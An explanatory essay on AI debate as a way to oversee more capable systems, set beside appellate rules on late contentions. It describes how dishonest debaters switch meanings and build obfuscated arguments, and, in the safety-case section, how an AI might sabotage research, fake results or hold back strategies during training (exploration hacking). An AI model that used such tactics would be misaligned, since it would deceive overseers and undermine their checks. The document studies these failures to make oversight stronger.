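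Zhang and colleagues measured realism in two ways. People compared pairs of remarks, some of them real, and chose the more realistic one. The researchers also wrote outrageous statements for the advocates to see whether the simulated justice would object. In these, the advocate behaved improperly in court, provoked the justice politically, or conceded the case and began arguing for the opponent.

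To measure usefulness, they checked how many legal issues from the real hearing came up in the system's questions, whether the questions were as varied as real ones, and whether their tone was challenging enough. They also planted ten types of flaw in advocates' statements, including false facts, bad comparisons and misleading numbers, and recorded whether the system's next question challenged the flaw.

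Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best average ranking, with and without the search tools, followed by Meta's Llama-3.3-70B. With ties counted as half a win, Gemini with tools won 56% of its comparisons for realism, while the justices' real remarks won 41% of theirs. These results don't show that the model questioned advocates better than the justices did, because some of the real remarks concerned procedure or courtroom logistics, and the people who made the comparisons had never argued an appeal.

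A system's realism ranking had little to do with how well it found the important issues. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, using only a prompt, covered more of the legal issues than any other system but ranked seventh of eight for realism. GPT-4o, also using only a prompt, ranked third for realism and last for coverage. Even the coverage scores are generous, because each system wrote questions as all nine justices and repeated the exercise three times. Five of the eight systems touched on more than 60% of the issues, but the best fully addressed only 41%.

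The best systems caught more than 80% of the planted flaws in seven of the ten categories. All of them struggled with misleading numbers and unrepresentative samples. A debater could use either to defend a false scientific claim, so a judge that misses them would be easy to fool on scientific questions.

The systems did much worse when the advocate said something outrageous. None objected to more than 40% of the breaches of courtroom manners. When the advocate conceded the case and argued for the other side, the simulated justices pushed back less than 10% of the time. People comparing the remarks also described Gemini without tools as too cooperative with the advocate. Yet the simulated justices' questions were on average more combative in tone than the real ones, so a model can evidently sound tough while going along with what the advocate has just said.

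In the *Yates* argument, Sotomayor immediately took up Badalamenti's concession about the catch log, which later appeared in Kagan's dissent. An AI judge that moved on to its next prepared challenge after such a concession would miss the most useful thing a dishonest debater could say. An AI judge could also confuse the two sides, as gpt-oss-120b often did when it mistook which party the advocate represented. In a debate, a judge that did this might ask the honest debater to defend the dishonest debater's claim, or credit a concession to the wrong side.

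These models are considerably weaker than the best ones of late 2026, which probably make such mistakes less often. But a better imitation of a justice would not necessarily be a better debate judge. Some of a justice's remarks are jokes or are aimed at colleagues, and these would not help a debate judge. Questioning that exposes an error may also look unrealistic, for instance if the judge asks for the same missing figure four times in a row.

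Zhang and colleagues scored single remarks without checking how an advocate would have replied. A test for debate judges would need to include the replies. Researchers could plant an error in one debater's case, let the judge question both sides for several turns, and record how often the answers exposed the error and whether the judge then reached the right verdict. They would also have to run the test on sound arguments, because a judge that invents counterexamples, as the smaller Qwen judge did, might do well at exposing errors simply by doubting everything.

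## What cross-examination can achieve and where it fails

In 2019, a team at OpenAI ran debates about physics puzzles in which one person defended the right answer and another a wrong one. The judges were capable and motivated, could interact with the debaters, and spent about an hour on a debate, but they did not reliably pick the right answer. *Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) describes how dishonest debaters evaded questions and changed what their claims meant. The team introduced a form of cross-examination to counter this.

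### How dishonest debaters escaped

The team took its puzzles from the book *Thinking Physics*. In one, the solver has to work out what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts. These judges lacked the concepts they needed, whereas the judges in the story debates were missing only the text. The physics judges are therefore a closer match for people supervising a system more capable than themselves.

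Barnes and colleagues wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes. They give no accuracy figures for the debates that failed, so their account is better evidence of how debates went wrong than of how often they did.

In one debate, the honest side asked whether the water level would stay the same if the ice had frozen unevenly, so that its density varied. The dishonest debater pretended not to know what "varying" meant and asked a new question of its own. Judges had trouble tracking which questions had been answered. The debaters often just repeated their most persuasive points.

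The team first tried to stop this by narrowing the debate each round. In every round, each debater supported a position with two to four short claims and then objected to the other's claims. A debater could concede an objection or challenge it. One challenged objection became the only subject of the next round, and whoever won the last round won the debate. By then, the judge had only a small, specific claim to assess.

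This made another trick more damaging. In a debate about an iceberg with air trapped inside, the dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means the ice alone, it does displace more water, but none has to spill, because the ice only takes over the space that the air had filled. If it means the ice and the air together, the amount of water displaced doesn't change. The dishonest debater could defend whichever step the honest debater challenged by choosing the meaning that made that step true.

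The honest debater could try to explain the switch, but this did not work reliably with only 250 characters for an argument. The judge could not simply penalise ambiguity either, because honest debaters also used vague phrases when space was short.

### Questioning a frozen copy

Cross-examination prevents a dishonest debater from waiting to see where it will be attacked before it answers. The system saves a copy of a debater each time that debater makes a statement. The opponent can later send a short question to the copy saved at any earlier statement. The copy answers without knowing what has happened since, including which part of its argument is under attack. The opponent can then show the question and answer to the judge in place of an argument. The questioning happens outside the main debate, so the judge reads only the exchanges that a debater chooses to show.

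Barnes and colleagues illustrate this with a debate about how many primes there are up to 20. The right answer is eight (2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19), but the dishonest debater says nine. The next round narrows the dispute to the numbers up to 10, where the dishonest debater says there are five primes instead of four. It can get to five by claiming that there are three primes up to 5 and two "between 5 and 10".

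| Meaning of "between 5 and 10" | Primes in the range | Where the argument fails |
|---|---|---|
| Includes 5 | 5 and 7 | The total counts 5 twice |
| Excludes 5 | 7 | The claim of two primes is false |

Before objecting, the honest debater asks a copy to define the range using < and >. In the example, the copy excludes 5, so the honest debater attacks the claim that the range contains two primes, and the judge only has to see that it contains one, 7. If the copy had included 5, the honest debater would have accepted the two primes and attacked the addition.

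Copies of a debater may also contradict one another. The rules let a debater ask the same question roughly ten times, so the honest debater can look for two conflicting answers and show them to the judge. If the copies refuse to choose a meaning, the honest debater can show the judge that refusal instead. Barnes and colleagues hope that a debater who won't say what a claim means will then be unable to build on it, though they accept that a mix of evasion and inconsistency might still work.

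Human debaters can't be copied, so Barnes and colleagues had to devise substitutes for copying. In one, each debater has a partner who leaves the room. If the honest debater suspects that the opponent has changed an answer to suit the current argument, the opponent's partner returns, sees only the debate up to the disputed statement, and answers the same question. The honest debater's partner then guesses which answer came from the person who had seen less, and a correct guess wins the debate. Barnes and colleagues had not tested this version when they described it. They call cross-examination promising in several practical examples but give no figures for its effect on accuracy.

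An appellate brief has a little of the same effect because it records what an advocate said earlier, though nobody can get an answer to a new question from it. Martinez used this record in *Yates* when he compared his opponent's two briefs.

### How a short debate checks a long computation

The theoretical case for cross-examination starts with how debate narrows a dispute. Suppose a computation begins with 1 and doubles it eight times, giving 256, but a dishonest debater claims the result is 260. When asked for the value after four doublings, the dishonest debater correctly says 16, so the honest debater challenges the second half. The dishonest debater then gives 65 as the value after six doublings. Doubling 16 twice gives 64, so the honest debater challenges those two doublings. Finally, the dishonest debater gives 32 as the value after five. The judge now only has to check whether doubling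 32 gives 65.

Three choices were enough to locate one mistake among eight steps, and twenty would be enough for about a million steps. The judge also needed very little of what the debaters said. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) measures this amount as the smallest number of bits of a transcript that a judge must inspect to decide correctly.

Irving and colleagues proved that debate between perfect players lets a judge with limited time decide any question in the complexity class PSPACE. These are the questions a computer can answer, however long it takes, using memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, such as its square. Without debate, the judge could confirm only answers to questions in NP, the class in which someone can supply a proof short enough to check directly, such as a completed sudoku.

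The halving method works for PSPACE because the debaters can write down the complete state of the computation at any moment, like the 16 or the 65 above. The larger class NEXP contains questions whose "yes" answers have proofs that may be exponentially long. For a question of 100 symbols, a proof might take 2¹⁰⁰ steps, more than a million trillion trillion. A hundred halvings would still reach a single step, but a state halfway through might be too large for the judge to read. The debaters can then only describe it, and many different states will fit the description.

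A dishonest debater can exploit this as it exploited "the iceberg", by describing the middle state vaguely. If the honest debater challenges the first half, the dishonest debater takes that description to mean a state that the first half could produce. If the honest debater challenges the second half, the dishonest debater takes it to mean a state that could lead to the claimed result. At the first split, a single question may expose the switch, because the starting and final states are exact. After another split or two, both ends of the disputed stretch are vague as well. There may then be exponentially many readings to rule out, and the honest debater can't tell which half to challenge.

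With cross-examination, the honest debater can ask a copy of its opponent, saved at the start of the debate, for any single digit of any state. The copy has no record of which half is in dispute, so it can't adapt its answer. Because the honest debater is a copy of the same model, it can predict the answers. The dishonest debater is in effect committed to a complete but unwritten table of states.

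The table starts from the right state and ends at the wrong result, so it must contain an impossible step. The honest debater finds that step by repeatedly halving the part of the table left to search. A single step involves only a few digits, which the judge can read. If the dishonest debater changes one of them, the honest debater shows the judge the digit in the earlier copy. In this way, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP.

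### What the proof takes for granted

The proof needs debaters with unlimited computing power, because the honest debater must be able to find a bad step in a table larger than any computer could store. The proof also needs the copies to be truly isolated. If a copy could infer from the wording of a question which step was under attack, it could adapt its answer.

Barnes and colleagues tell the judge to assume that at least one debater is perfectly honest. A proven lie then settles the debate, and the judge can accept any claim both debaters agree on. The assumption will often be false, but they argue that this doesn't change the best strategy. If an honest debater beats any dishonest one more than half the time, a debater who wants to win should be honest. Early in training, though, both debaters may be dishonest, and the judge may then fail to reward the one that lies less, which would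 make it harder for either to learn honesty.

Repeated questioning creates another risk because debaters choose which answers to show. If copies of an honest debater make a mistake in 5% of their answers, asking ten times gives about a 40% chance of at least one mistake. A dishonest debater could show a mistaken answer and hide the correct ones. Barnes and colleagues allow this selection. Showing the judge every answer to the same question would be a simple protection, though it would add some reading time.

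Training may also fail to settle on a stable strategy. Cross-examination rewards a debater for being unpredictable to its opponent while staying consistent with its earlier copies, but the debater, its opponent and the copies are all the same model. Barnes and colleagues compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two pairs of identical players, in which partners cannot coordinate in secret and lose unless they make the same move. They think this game has no equilibrium, meaning that some player can always gain by changing strategy. If so, the proof that an honest debater can win would not guarantee that training produces one.

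Debaters can also mislead without contradicting themselves. Dishonest debaters in the physics experiments often broke a problem down in an unhelpful way and then made claims that were individually true. To deal with this, Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (December 2020), added a question to each round about whether the claims supported the answer, which the honest debater could choose to dispute. The problem remains, and *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that a judge may verify the right proposition and still accept an interpretation of the evidence that a debater chose strategically.

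### Why the judge's own questions are different

In interactive debate, the judge questions a live debater who knows everything said so far, whereas in cross-examination a debater questions a copy of the other debater that doesn't know why the question is being asked.

Who asks the questions probably matters more. The honest debater asked about "between 5 and 10" because it could see that the dishonest argument failed on either reading. A judge who had not noticed the ambiguity would have no reason to ask. The physics judges could interact with the debaters for an hour, but they didn't understand the subject well enough to know which vague phrase was important.

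In the proofs, the human answers a narrow question once the debaters have isolated it, so they do not cover a judge who asks questions in this way. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), which concerns a person questioning a single model, also notes that formal analyses of debate give the human a different role. The NEXP result is therefore not evidence that a judge should take over the questioning.

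A protocol could still use the same isolation by sending the judge's questions to a frozen copy of the debater. This would stop the debater from tailoring its answers, though the judge would still have to work out what to ask. Khan and colleagues found no benefit from letting judges ask questions, but their judges questioned live debaters, so frozen copies might still help.

### Errors that neither debater can find

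Cross-examination works when the honest debater knows which answer would expose the flaw. Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater can often avoid exposure by building an obfuscated argument, whose error neither side can locate.

In one strategy, a dishonest debater defends a false claim, F, by picking another claim, A, that is about as likely to be true as false. It then asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". One of the two must be false, but an opponent who doesn't know whether A is true can't tell which. The dishonest debater can split each statement again in the same way, leaving four statements, exactly one of them false. After ten rounds of splitting there are 1,024 statements, and still only one is false. An opponent who follows one branch at random has less than a 0.1% chance of reaching the false one.

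Cross-examining copies of the dishonest debater does not help here. They can answer every question consistently, because they don't know where the error is either.

A more concrete example uses RSA-2048, a huge number known to be the product of smaller primes, although nobody has found them. The honest debater offers a proof that a quick test for such numbers is reliable. The dishonest debater replies that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below some value X and none above it. The honest debater would have to find a factor to say which half of that reply is false. Barnes and Christiano doubted that this trick would fool a judge, because it looks different from an honest proof. They were more worried by the physics puzzles, because as far as they could tell, they could build obfuscated arguments for every one they had studied, and these looked much like honest arguments.

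Barnes ran into the problem while playing both sides of a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. She built the dishonest case on Bernoulli's principle, which relates the speed of a fluid to its pressure. She was fairly sure the argument was wrong, because without friction a difference between the pipes would allow a perpetual motion machine, but she couldn't find the faulty step.

The honest debater can't simply tell the judge that the opponent's argument is too complicated to trust, because honest arguments are also long and a dishonest debater can make the same complaint about them. In the honest arguments that Barnes and Christiano examined, a judge often needed to be at least 99% sure of a single small step to reach the right verdict, which is difficult when the physics is unfamiliar.

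Experts often recognize a wrong argument because they have seen many similar cases, and they may have no step-by-step reason to give a judge. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that AI systems' advantage over people will probably come less from computing power than from facts about the world that people haven't learned, and that theories of oversight should start from learning. A debate that breaks arguments into steps may have trouble conveying this kind of knowledge, even when both debaters have it.

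### How a few checks can mislead

With obfuscated arguments, limited checking can also leave a judge worse off. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, one of them wrong, and the judge checks 20 at random. There is a 98% chance that all 20 will be correct, compared with 100% for a sound argument. If the judge initially thought the argument was equally likely to be sound or flawed, finding 20 correct steps should raise the probability that it is sound to only about 50.5%. A judge who is reassured by those steps and accepts the argument would have done better to check nothing and stay undecided.

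Checking claims can mislead a judge in shorter debates too. A judge who can verify only a few claims might check one that is true but irrelevant, and then trust the debater who made it. The judge might also reject an honest statement because one detail is unsupported, even though the point that matters is right. Questions from the judge carry both risks. For example, an accurate answer to an unimportant question can make a dishonest debater seem reliable.

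Someone who checked all 1,000 steps would find the error, and so would someone who checked only the step that contains it. The danger comes from checking a small, badly chosen part and drawing a conclusion about the whole.

### Writing out the whole argument

One way to avoid obfuscation is to make every step of the reasoning explicit. In the protocols from *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024), a debater writes out its reasoning in steps small enough for a person to check. The opponent can then point to a bad step, and a person needs to judge only that step.

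The honest debater no longer needs unlimited computing power. If solving a problem takes T steps, the honest debater can win in roughly T log T steps, which is not much more. The number of human judgements stays the same regardless of T, and the guarantee holds even if the dishonest debater has unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a model drafting a contract, where a misplaced comma can cost millions. A person would have to read only a small, fixed number of sentences, however long the contract was.

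The drawback is that somebody has to write the full argument. For a large computer program, this would mean documentation that answered every plausible criticism in advance. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) explains why this may be impossible in practice. An AI system's own reasoning can be short even when a version that a person could check is far too long to produce. Expanding only part of the argument, as in the physics debates, would avoid this problem but bring back the risk of obfuscation.

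### Putting probabilities on the steps

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) keeps the short debate but changes the opponent's task. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, only has to say how likely each one is to be true, and doesn't have to find the false one. Alice then picks a claim where she thinks Bob's estimate is wrong and says whether the estimate is too high or too low. The debate continues on that claim until it reaches something that a person can judge directly. Alice gains when she correctly spots an error in Bob's estimates, and Bob loses the same amount.

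Suppose Alice makes ten claims, one of them false, and neither side knows which. Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. Alice has to pick one, and it is probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by only 0.1. If she obfuscates again in the next round, the error shrinks to about 0.01. Her reward depends on the size of the error, so she gains almost nothing from an argument whose flaw she can't find.

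Bob could abuse this by doubting everything an honest Alice said. The protocol therefore works only if she can find a stable argument, meaning one in which small doubts about the parts do not add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. More exactly, an argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each part has at most probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most probability ρε of changing.

Suppose the question is whether most studies show that a drug works, and two-thirds of them do. To overturn the majority, at least a quarter of the favourable studies, or one-sixth of the total, would have to be wrong, so ρ = 4. A proof with 100 steps fails if any one of them is wrong. If each step has a 1% chance of error, the errors could be arranged so that exactly one step is always wrong and the proof always fails, so ρ = 100.

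Alice will tend to lose with an unstable argument even if it is correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because their protocol can't distinguish correct unstable arguments from false ones. Instability makes the protocol less useful but doesn't let dishonest arguments succeed. They suggest that debaters might give machine-checked proofs for mathematical claims and use the protocol for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

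The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions, not for each one. It establishes that a suitable Bob exists, but not that training will find him. The bound on his computation includes a factor of 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of claims into which Alice divides each argument. With ten claims, that factor is about a billion. An early version of the main theorem contained an error in the definition of stability, which three of the authors later found and corrected.

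### Objecting to fragile arguments

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a newer protocol that removes some of these limits. Alice again divides her claim into smaller ones and states which are true. Bob can object that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, and if he is right, she loses at once. Otherwise, he picks one of the smaller claims at random, favouring those that matter most to the conclusion, and the debate continues on that claim.

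Suppose Alice says that two-thirds of the published papers support her and that a majority would be enough. If she is lying about having a majority, at least a quarter of the papers she cites must fail to support her. Bob therefore has at least a one-in-four chance of picking a bad one, even if he knows nothing about the papers. But if she claims that 50 of 99 papers support her, a single bad one is enough to overturn the conclusion, and he might have to check all 50 to find it. The rules let him reject that argument for being too fragile.

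In a debate with d levels, the chance of catching a lie is at least 1/ρᵈ, where ρ is the limit on sensitivity. With ρ = 4 and three levels, the chance is at least 1 in 64, so about 190 repetitions give a 95% chance of catching the lie. If every claim rested on 99 smaller ones, a full check would cover 970,299 claims at the lowest level.

The guarantee covers each individual question, and honesty is the best strategy for both debaters whatever the other does. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it uses human judgement only to get verdicts on particular claims. A substantially better protocol would need some further knowledge of how people judge, and Li and colleagues leave open what that might be.

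Both protocols handle obfuscation by requiring Bob, the opponent, to know only how uncertain the claims are or how much the conclusion depends on each, not where the error is. A judge who can't follow the details could ask a debater similar questions, such as how many of its sources would have to be wrong before the conclusion failed. The judge wouldn't need to know where to look for an error to ask this, but the proofs don't address whether the judge would understand the answer.

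### What a safety case would need

Buhl and colleagues consider where such a protocol might fit in a full argument that an AI system is safe. They imagine an AI agent that does AI research inside a sealed data centre. It might do a week or two of human labour in 12 hours and send back something like a research paper. The main danger they examine is sabotage, such as faking results.

The developer would have to defend four claims: that training has taught the agent to play the debate game well, that playing well means giving correct answers in all but a small fraction of cases, that the error rate stays low after release because training by debate continues, and that a few errors cannot cause unacceptable harm in this setting. Buhl and colleagues do not think anyone can make a strong argument of this kind with current techniques.

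Cross-examination could fail at the first of these claims. A model might deliberately avoid certain strategies in training so that training never reinforces them. Buhl and colleagues call this exploration hacking, and give as one example a debater that withholds good counterarguments it doesn't want people to know about. Such a debater could just as easily avoid asking its opponent a damaging question. The judge would then see no contradiction and might conclude that there was none.

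The second claim depends on avoiding obfuscated arguments, and the sketch relies on prover-estimator debate to avoid them. But prover-estimator debate, unlike cross-examination, does not penalize inconsistent definitions, so the trick from the iceberg debate can work again. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, points out in its post on the sketch that a debater could define a term differently in different parts of an argument. If each human judge sees only one small claim, every claim may look correct even though the whole argument is invalid.

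One of UK AISI's open research problems is therefore to find an improved protocol that restores counterarguments and cross-examination while still resisting obfuscation. The protocol of Li and colleagues doesn't solve this problem. Their proofs treat each smaller claim as a precise question with one correct answer, so they don't cover a debater who changes the meaning of a word between claims.

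## The rule against contentions first raised at oral argument

In 2008, the North Carolina company Cruise Connections agreed to supply the Royal Canadian Mounted Police with three cruise ships to house security staff at the Vancouver Winter Olympics. The police terminated the contract after a dispute over Canadian taxes, and Cruise Connections sued in a US federal court. Canada was immune from the suit unless the termination had a "direct effect" in the United States. The trial judge found no such effect and dismissed the case.

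On appeal, Cruise Connections relied mainly on agreements it had been about to sign with two American cruise lines. The police's brief attacked two smaller losses but did not answer the claim about these agreements. At oral argument, the police's lawyer contended that losing the agreements could not count because it had not harmed Cruise Connections. In *Cruise Connections Charter Management 1, LP v. Attorney General of Canada*, Judge Tatel (2010) replied that "we rarely consider contentions made for the first time at oral argument", and called this rule long-established.

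He answered the contention anyway. He wrote that the statute requires a direct effect in the United States but does not require that the effect harm the person suing. The court reversed the dismissal and sent the case back, so the rule against late contentions did not decide the outcome.

The late contention was easy to answer because it concerned only the meaning of a statute and needed no new evidence. It also concerned jurisdiction, the court's power to hear the case, which a court must check even when no party raises the issue. Tatel did not give this duty as a reason for answering, but it would have made ignoring the lawyer awkward.

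### From the trial court to the rehearing petition

A contention can be too late well before oral argument. *Preservation Rules in the Federal Courts of Appeals* (Speir and Mohebbi, 2015) traces the cut-offs for raising one, mainly through decisions of the Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court based in Denver.

The earliest cut-off is in the trial court, where a party must alert the judge to an issue and seek a ruling on it. A vague or passing mention is not enough. The Tenth Circuit says it does not want to become a "second-shot" forum for back-up theories. The restriction is looser for an appellee, who can defend the trial court's decision on almost any ground the record supports, provided the appellant has had a fair chance to respond. An appellant who wants a reversal on a new ground must meet a much harder test, called plain error.

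The appellant must put every contention in the opening brief. A contention that the brief only outlines may also be lost, because judges will not build the argument for the party. The reply brief is normally too late for a new contention, since the appellee cannot file another brief to answer it. The Tenth Circuit makes an exception when the new argument responds to something in the appellee's brief.

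The Tenth Circuit's stated rule is stricter than Tatel's because it bars parties from raising any new issue at oral argument. But the court has at least once considered a claim of plain error that a lawyer first made at the hearing, though it found no such error.

In *Yates*, the case about the discarded fish, the claim that the statute was too vague was raised in time in the brief but, according to Justice Breyer, not in the trial court.

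The consequences also depend on why a party failed to raise a contention. A party who deliberately waived it normally cannot revive it. For instance, a party cannot persuade a trial judge to do something and then appeal because the judge did it. If the party merely forfeited the contention, an appellate court may still correct a plain error. Judges often say that a party has "waived" whatever its opening brief leaves out, although most such omissions are forfeitures.

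An opponent can also lose the right to object to a late contention by objecting too late, which lawyers call "forfeiting the forfeiture". In one Tenth Circuit case that Speir and Mohebbi cite, an appellee first objected in a letter sent after oral argument, and the court refused to consider the objection because it came too late.

### Illinois and England

Under Illinois Supreme Court Rule 341(h)(7), an appellant forfeits any point not argued in the opening brief and may not raise it in the reply brief, at oral argument or in a petition for rehearing, which asks the court to reconsider a decision it has already announced. A new contention in that petition would be especially unfair to the winning side, because the loser has read the court's reasons and can look for an argument that avoids them.

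In England and Wales, the equivalent for civil appeals is rule 52.21(5) of the Civil Procedure Rules. At the hearing, a party may not rely on a matter missing from its appeal notice, the document that sets out its grounds, unless the court gives permission. The English rule ties the parties to an earlier and shorter document than the Illinois rule does, but it lets an advocate ask permission to raise a late point. The judges can then consider whether the other side has had time to prepare, and can adjourn or make the late party pay the extra costs.

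The Illinois rule mentions no such permission. But Illinois courts treat forfeiture as a limit on the parties and not on the court, so judges there can also consider a late point when they think justice requires it. The two rules probably differ less in practice than their wording suggests. I prefer the English form because it makes the advocate ask openly for an exception, so the opponent can object before the judges decide.

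### What counts as a new contention

Under the federal rules, a party that discovers an important precedent after filing its brief, or even after the hearing, can tell the court about it in a short letter. The precedent may help the court decide an issue that both sides have already argued, but the party can't use the letter to raise a new issue.

An advocate can also explain an existing contention more fully. Badalamenti, for example, relied increasingly on the phrase about false entries, but he was still supporting the same reading of "tangible object", so his opponent did not need a new case to answer him.

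A point related to an earlier one is harder to classify. Speir and Mohebbi describe an appellant who had challenged how the trial court analysed a legal rule and then argued on appeal that the rule did not apply at all. The Tenth Circuit found a "palpable distinction" between the two arguments. Accepting that a rule applies but disputing the result is different from denying that it applies, even though both positions may lead to the same outcome.

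Whether a contention looks new can depend on how broadly someone describes it. The Canadian police had argued from the start that there was no direct effect in the United States. If that was their contention, their lawyer said nothing new at the hearing. But the claim that an effect must harm the plaintiff was a separate reason for that conclusion, and Cruise Connections would have needed a separate answer to it. What the opponent would have had to prepare seems a better test than whether both points fit the same broad description.

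An answer to a judge's question can fall on either side of this line. When Breyer asked for a way to narrow the statute in *Yates*, Badalamenti improvised a limit to business records. He could hardly refuse to answer, and the suggestion helped the justices see how far his position extended. But if the court had decided the case on that limit, the government would have lost to a reading that nobody had worked out before the hearing.

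### Why courts exclude late contentions

The most obvious reason for the rule is that the other side needs notice. An opponent who first hears a contention at the hearing has minutes to think of an answer and no chance to research one. The problem is worse when the contention depends on facts, because the record is closed and the opponent cannot call a witness who might have disproved it. *Singleton v. Wulff* (Blackmun, 1976), the Supreme Court's main decision on new issues on appeal, quotes an earlier case saying that parties must be able to offer all the evidence they think relevant.

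The judges also need notice, because they have prepared with the parties' contentions in mind and will hear at most a rushed reply to a new one. The Tenth Circuit gives this as a reason for excluding new arguments even from a reply brief, warning that they risk an "improvident or ill-advised opinion".

A cut-off also stops advocates from holding back arguments for tactical reasons. Without one, an appellant could save its best contention for rebuttal, when the appellee has no time left to respond. A party could also try one theory on the trial judge and keep another for the appeal. It is unclear how often lawyers would do this. A lawyer with a winning argument usually has good reason to use it immediately, so many late contentions are probably honest oversights. The rule can prevent some of these oversights, though not all, by making lawyers prepare more carefully.

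The remaining reason is finality. If an appellant could always win with a contention the trial judge never heard, the trial would settle very little, and each reversal might require another trial. Some reversals create much less work than others. The federal appeals court in New York has reasoned that judges should forgive a missed objection to a sentence more readily than a missed objection at trial, because a new sentencing hearing usually takes less than a day.

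The main objection is that a court may knowingly leave an error in place. In *Greenlaw v. United States* (2008), a trial judge had given a defendant 10 years in prison when the law required 25. The government mentioned the mistake in its brief but had not appealed the sentence. The appeals court corrected it anyway, and the Supreme Court held that it should not have. Chin points out in *Lawyers should lawyer, judges should judge* that the error was substantial and "crystal-clear".

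In *Greenlaw* the uncorrected error favoured a prisoner, but in other cases it will keep someone in prison. The need for notice cannot justify leaving such an error alone if the other side has had a full opportunity to respond. The only reasons left are finality and the division of work between courts and parties. Whether they are sufficient depends on how serious the error is, which is why the rule has exceptions.

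### When a late contention gets through

Jurisdiction is the firmest exception. The Constitution and Congress limit which cases federal courts may hear, and the parties cannot waive those limits. So any party can raise a jurisdictional defect at any stage, and the judges must raise it if the parties don't. Judge Laurence Silberman, who sat with Tatel in *Cruise Connections*, had a standing offer to buy lunch for any law clerk who found a jurisdictional defect the parties had missed, according to Miller's *Judge Silberman, Party Presentation, and the Non-Court Court* (2023).

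An appellant who has forfeited a contention can try to show plain error. The appellant must show an error that is clear under current law, which usually means that a binding precedent settles the question. If other appeals courts disagree about the question, the error is almost never plain. The appellant must also show a reasonable probability that the error changed the result, and that it seriously damages the fairness, integrity or public reputation of the courts. Even then, the judges may decline to correct it.

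This test removes much of the danger in a late contention, because the opponent loses less by having little time to respond if precedent already settles the legal question. Judges apply the law as it stands at the time of the appeal, so a ruling that was right when the trial judge made it can become plain error after a new Supreme Court decision. The Tenth Circuit expects the appellant to argue each part of the test and will not make the argument for them.

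Blackmun described a broader discretion in *Singleton*. Two doctors had challenged a Missouri law that denied public funding for abortions that were not "medically indicated". The trial court dismissed their case because it thought they lacked standing to sue. The appeals court disagreed and also declared the law unconstitutional. The state official defending the law had so far argued only that the doctors lacked standing, and had never filed an answer on whether the law was valid.

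The Supreme Court agreed that the doctors could sue but reversed the ruling on the law itself. Blackmun wrote that appellate courts do not normally consider issues the trial court has not decided, but that they have discretion to do so in individual cases, such as when the right answer is "beyond any doubt" or when refusing would cause injustice. *Singleton* was neither kind of case, because no Supreme Court decision had settled the question and the official had had no chance to defend the law.

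The appeals court had called the Missouri law "obviously unconstitutional" without hearing the state's defence. A question can seem clear because only one side has addressed it, so a judge's confidence is a poor reason to skip the other side's reply.

Speir and Mohebbi list other considerations that guide this discretion in the Tenth Circuit. Judges are more willing to hear a new contention if it raises a purely legal question, if the record already contains the necessary facts, or if it would let them avoid a difficult constitutional issue. They are less willing if it would surprise the opponent. The lawyer in *Cruise Connections* raised a purely legal question, which may be another reason the judges answered him.

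### Asking both sides for another brief

A court can respond to a late contention by ordering supplemental briefing, in which both sides write about the new point after the hearing, rather than ignoring the point or deciding it unprepared. In *Babb v. Wilkie*, a case about age discrimination in federal employment, the Supreme Court ordered briefs on a lawyer's assertion, first made at oral argument, about what other remedies the employee might have. The case appears in a list of such orders at the end of the Court's decision in *United States v. Sineneng-Smith* (2020).

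Supplemental briefs give the opponent time to answer and the judges something to study, but they delay the decision. They do less to discourage advocates from holding points back for tactical reasons, because a point raised late still gets heard. They also cannot supply missing evidence, so if the contention depends on a fact that nobody tried to prove, the court has to send the case back or disregard the contention.

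Judges also show the parties what interests them when they order more briefs. In *Trump v. Illinois* (December 2025), the Supreme Court considered whether President Trump could send National Guard troops into Illinois under a law that applies when he is unable to enforce federal law "with the regular forces". The state and the federal government had not discussed the meaning of "regular forces" in their initial briefs. Martin Lederman, a law professor, argued in his own brief that the phrase meant the military, not civilian law enforcement. The court asked both sides for more briefs on the question, and Illinois adopted Lederman's reading. The court then ruled against the president on that basis.

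According to Morrison & Foerster's *Party Presentation At The Supreme Court*, Justice Alito objected in dissent that the court had invited an "eleventh-hour argument" that Illinois had already given up. But Little, in *January’s criminal law arguments*, notes that the trial court had discussed the phrase, and calls Alito's view of the waiver "highly debatable".

Bernstein, in *Outsourcing Interpretation*, raises a more general objection to Alito's position. Parties argue for readings that help them, and the correct reading of a law may help neither. If a court may choose only between the readings the parties propose, two litigants can settle what a law means for everyone else, including people who would later have argued for the correct reading.

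Alito had suggested a way to reduce this danger. A court that doubts a reading both sides accept can assume for the sake of argument that it is correct, decide the case on that basis, and leave the text's real meaning open for later litigants to argue. But the parties would still be bound by a result based on an assumption the judges doubted, and in *Trump v. Illinois* that result concerned the use of troops. This approach also works only when the parties agree on a reading. If they offer two wrong readings, the court has to choose one or find its own.

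### When the judges supply the contention

The rule against late contentions restrains advocates, while party presentation, the principle that the parties choose the issues, restrains judges as well. The Supreme Court has enforced that principle against appeals courts three times since 2020.

Evelyn Sineneng-Smith ran an immigration consultancy in California. She charged clients for applications that she knew could not lead to legal residence, and collected more than $3.3 million. A jury convicted her of encouraging people to stay in the country unlawfully. On appeal she argued that the law did not cover what she had done, or that it violated her own right to free speech. After a first hearing, the appeals court invited three outside organisations to argue a different point, that the law was invalid because it banned too much speech by other people. At a second hearing it gave them 20 minutes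 and her lawyer 10. It then overturned her convictions on the ground the organisations had argued.

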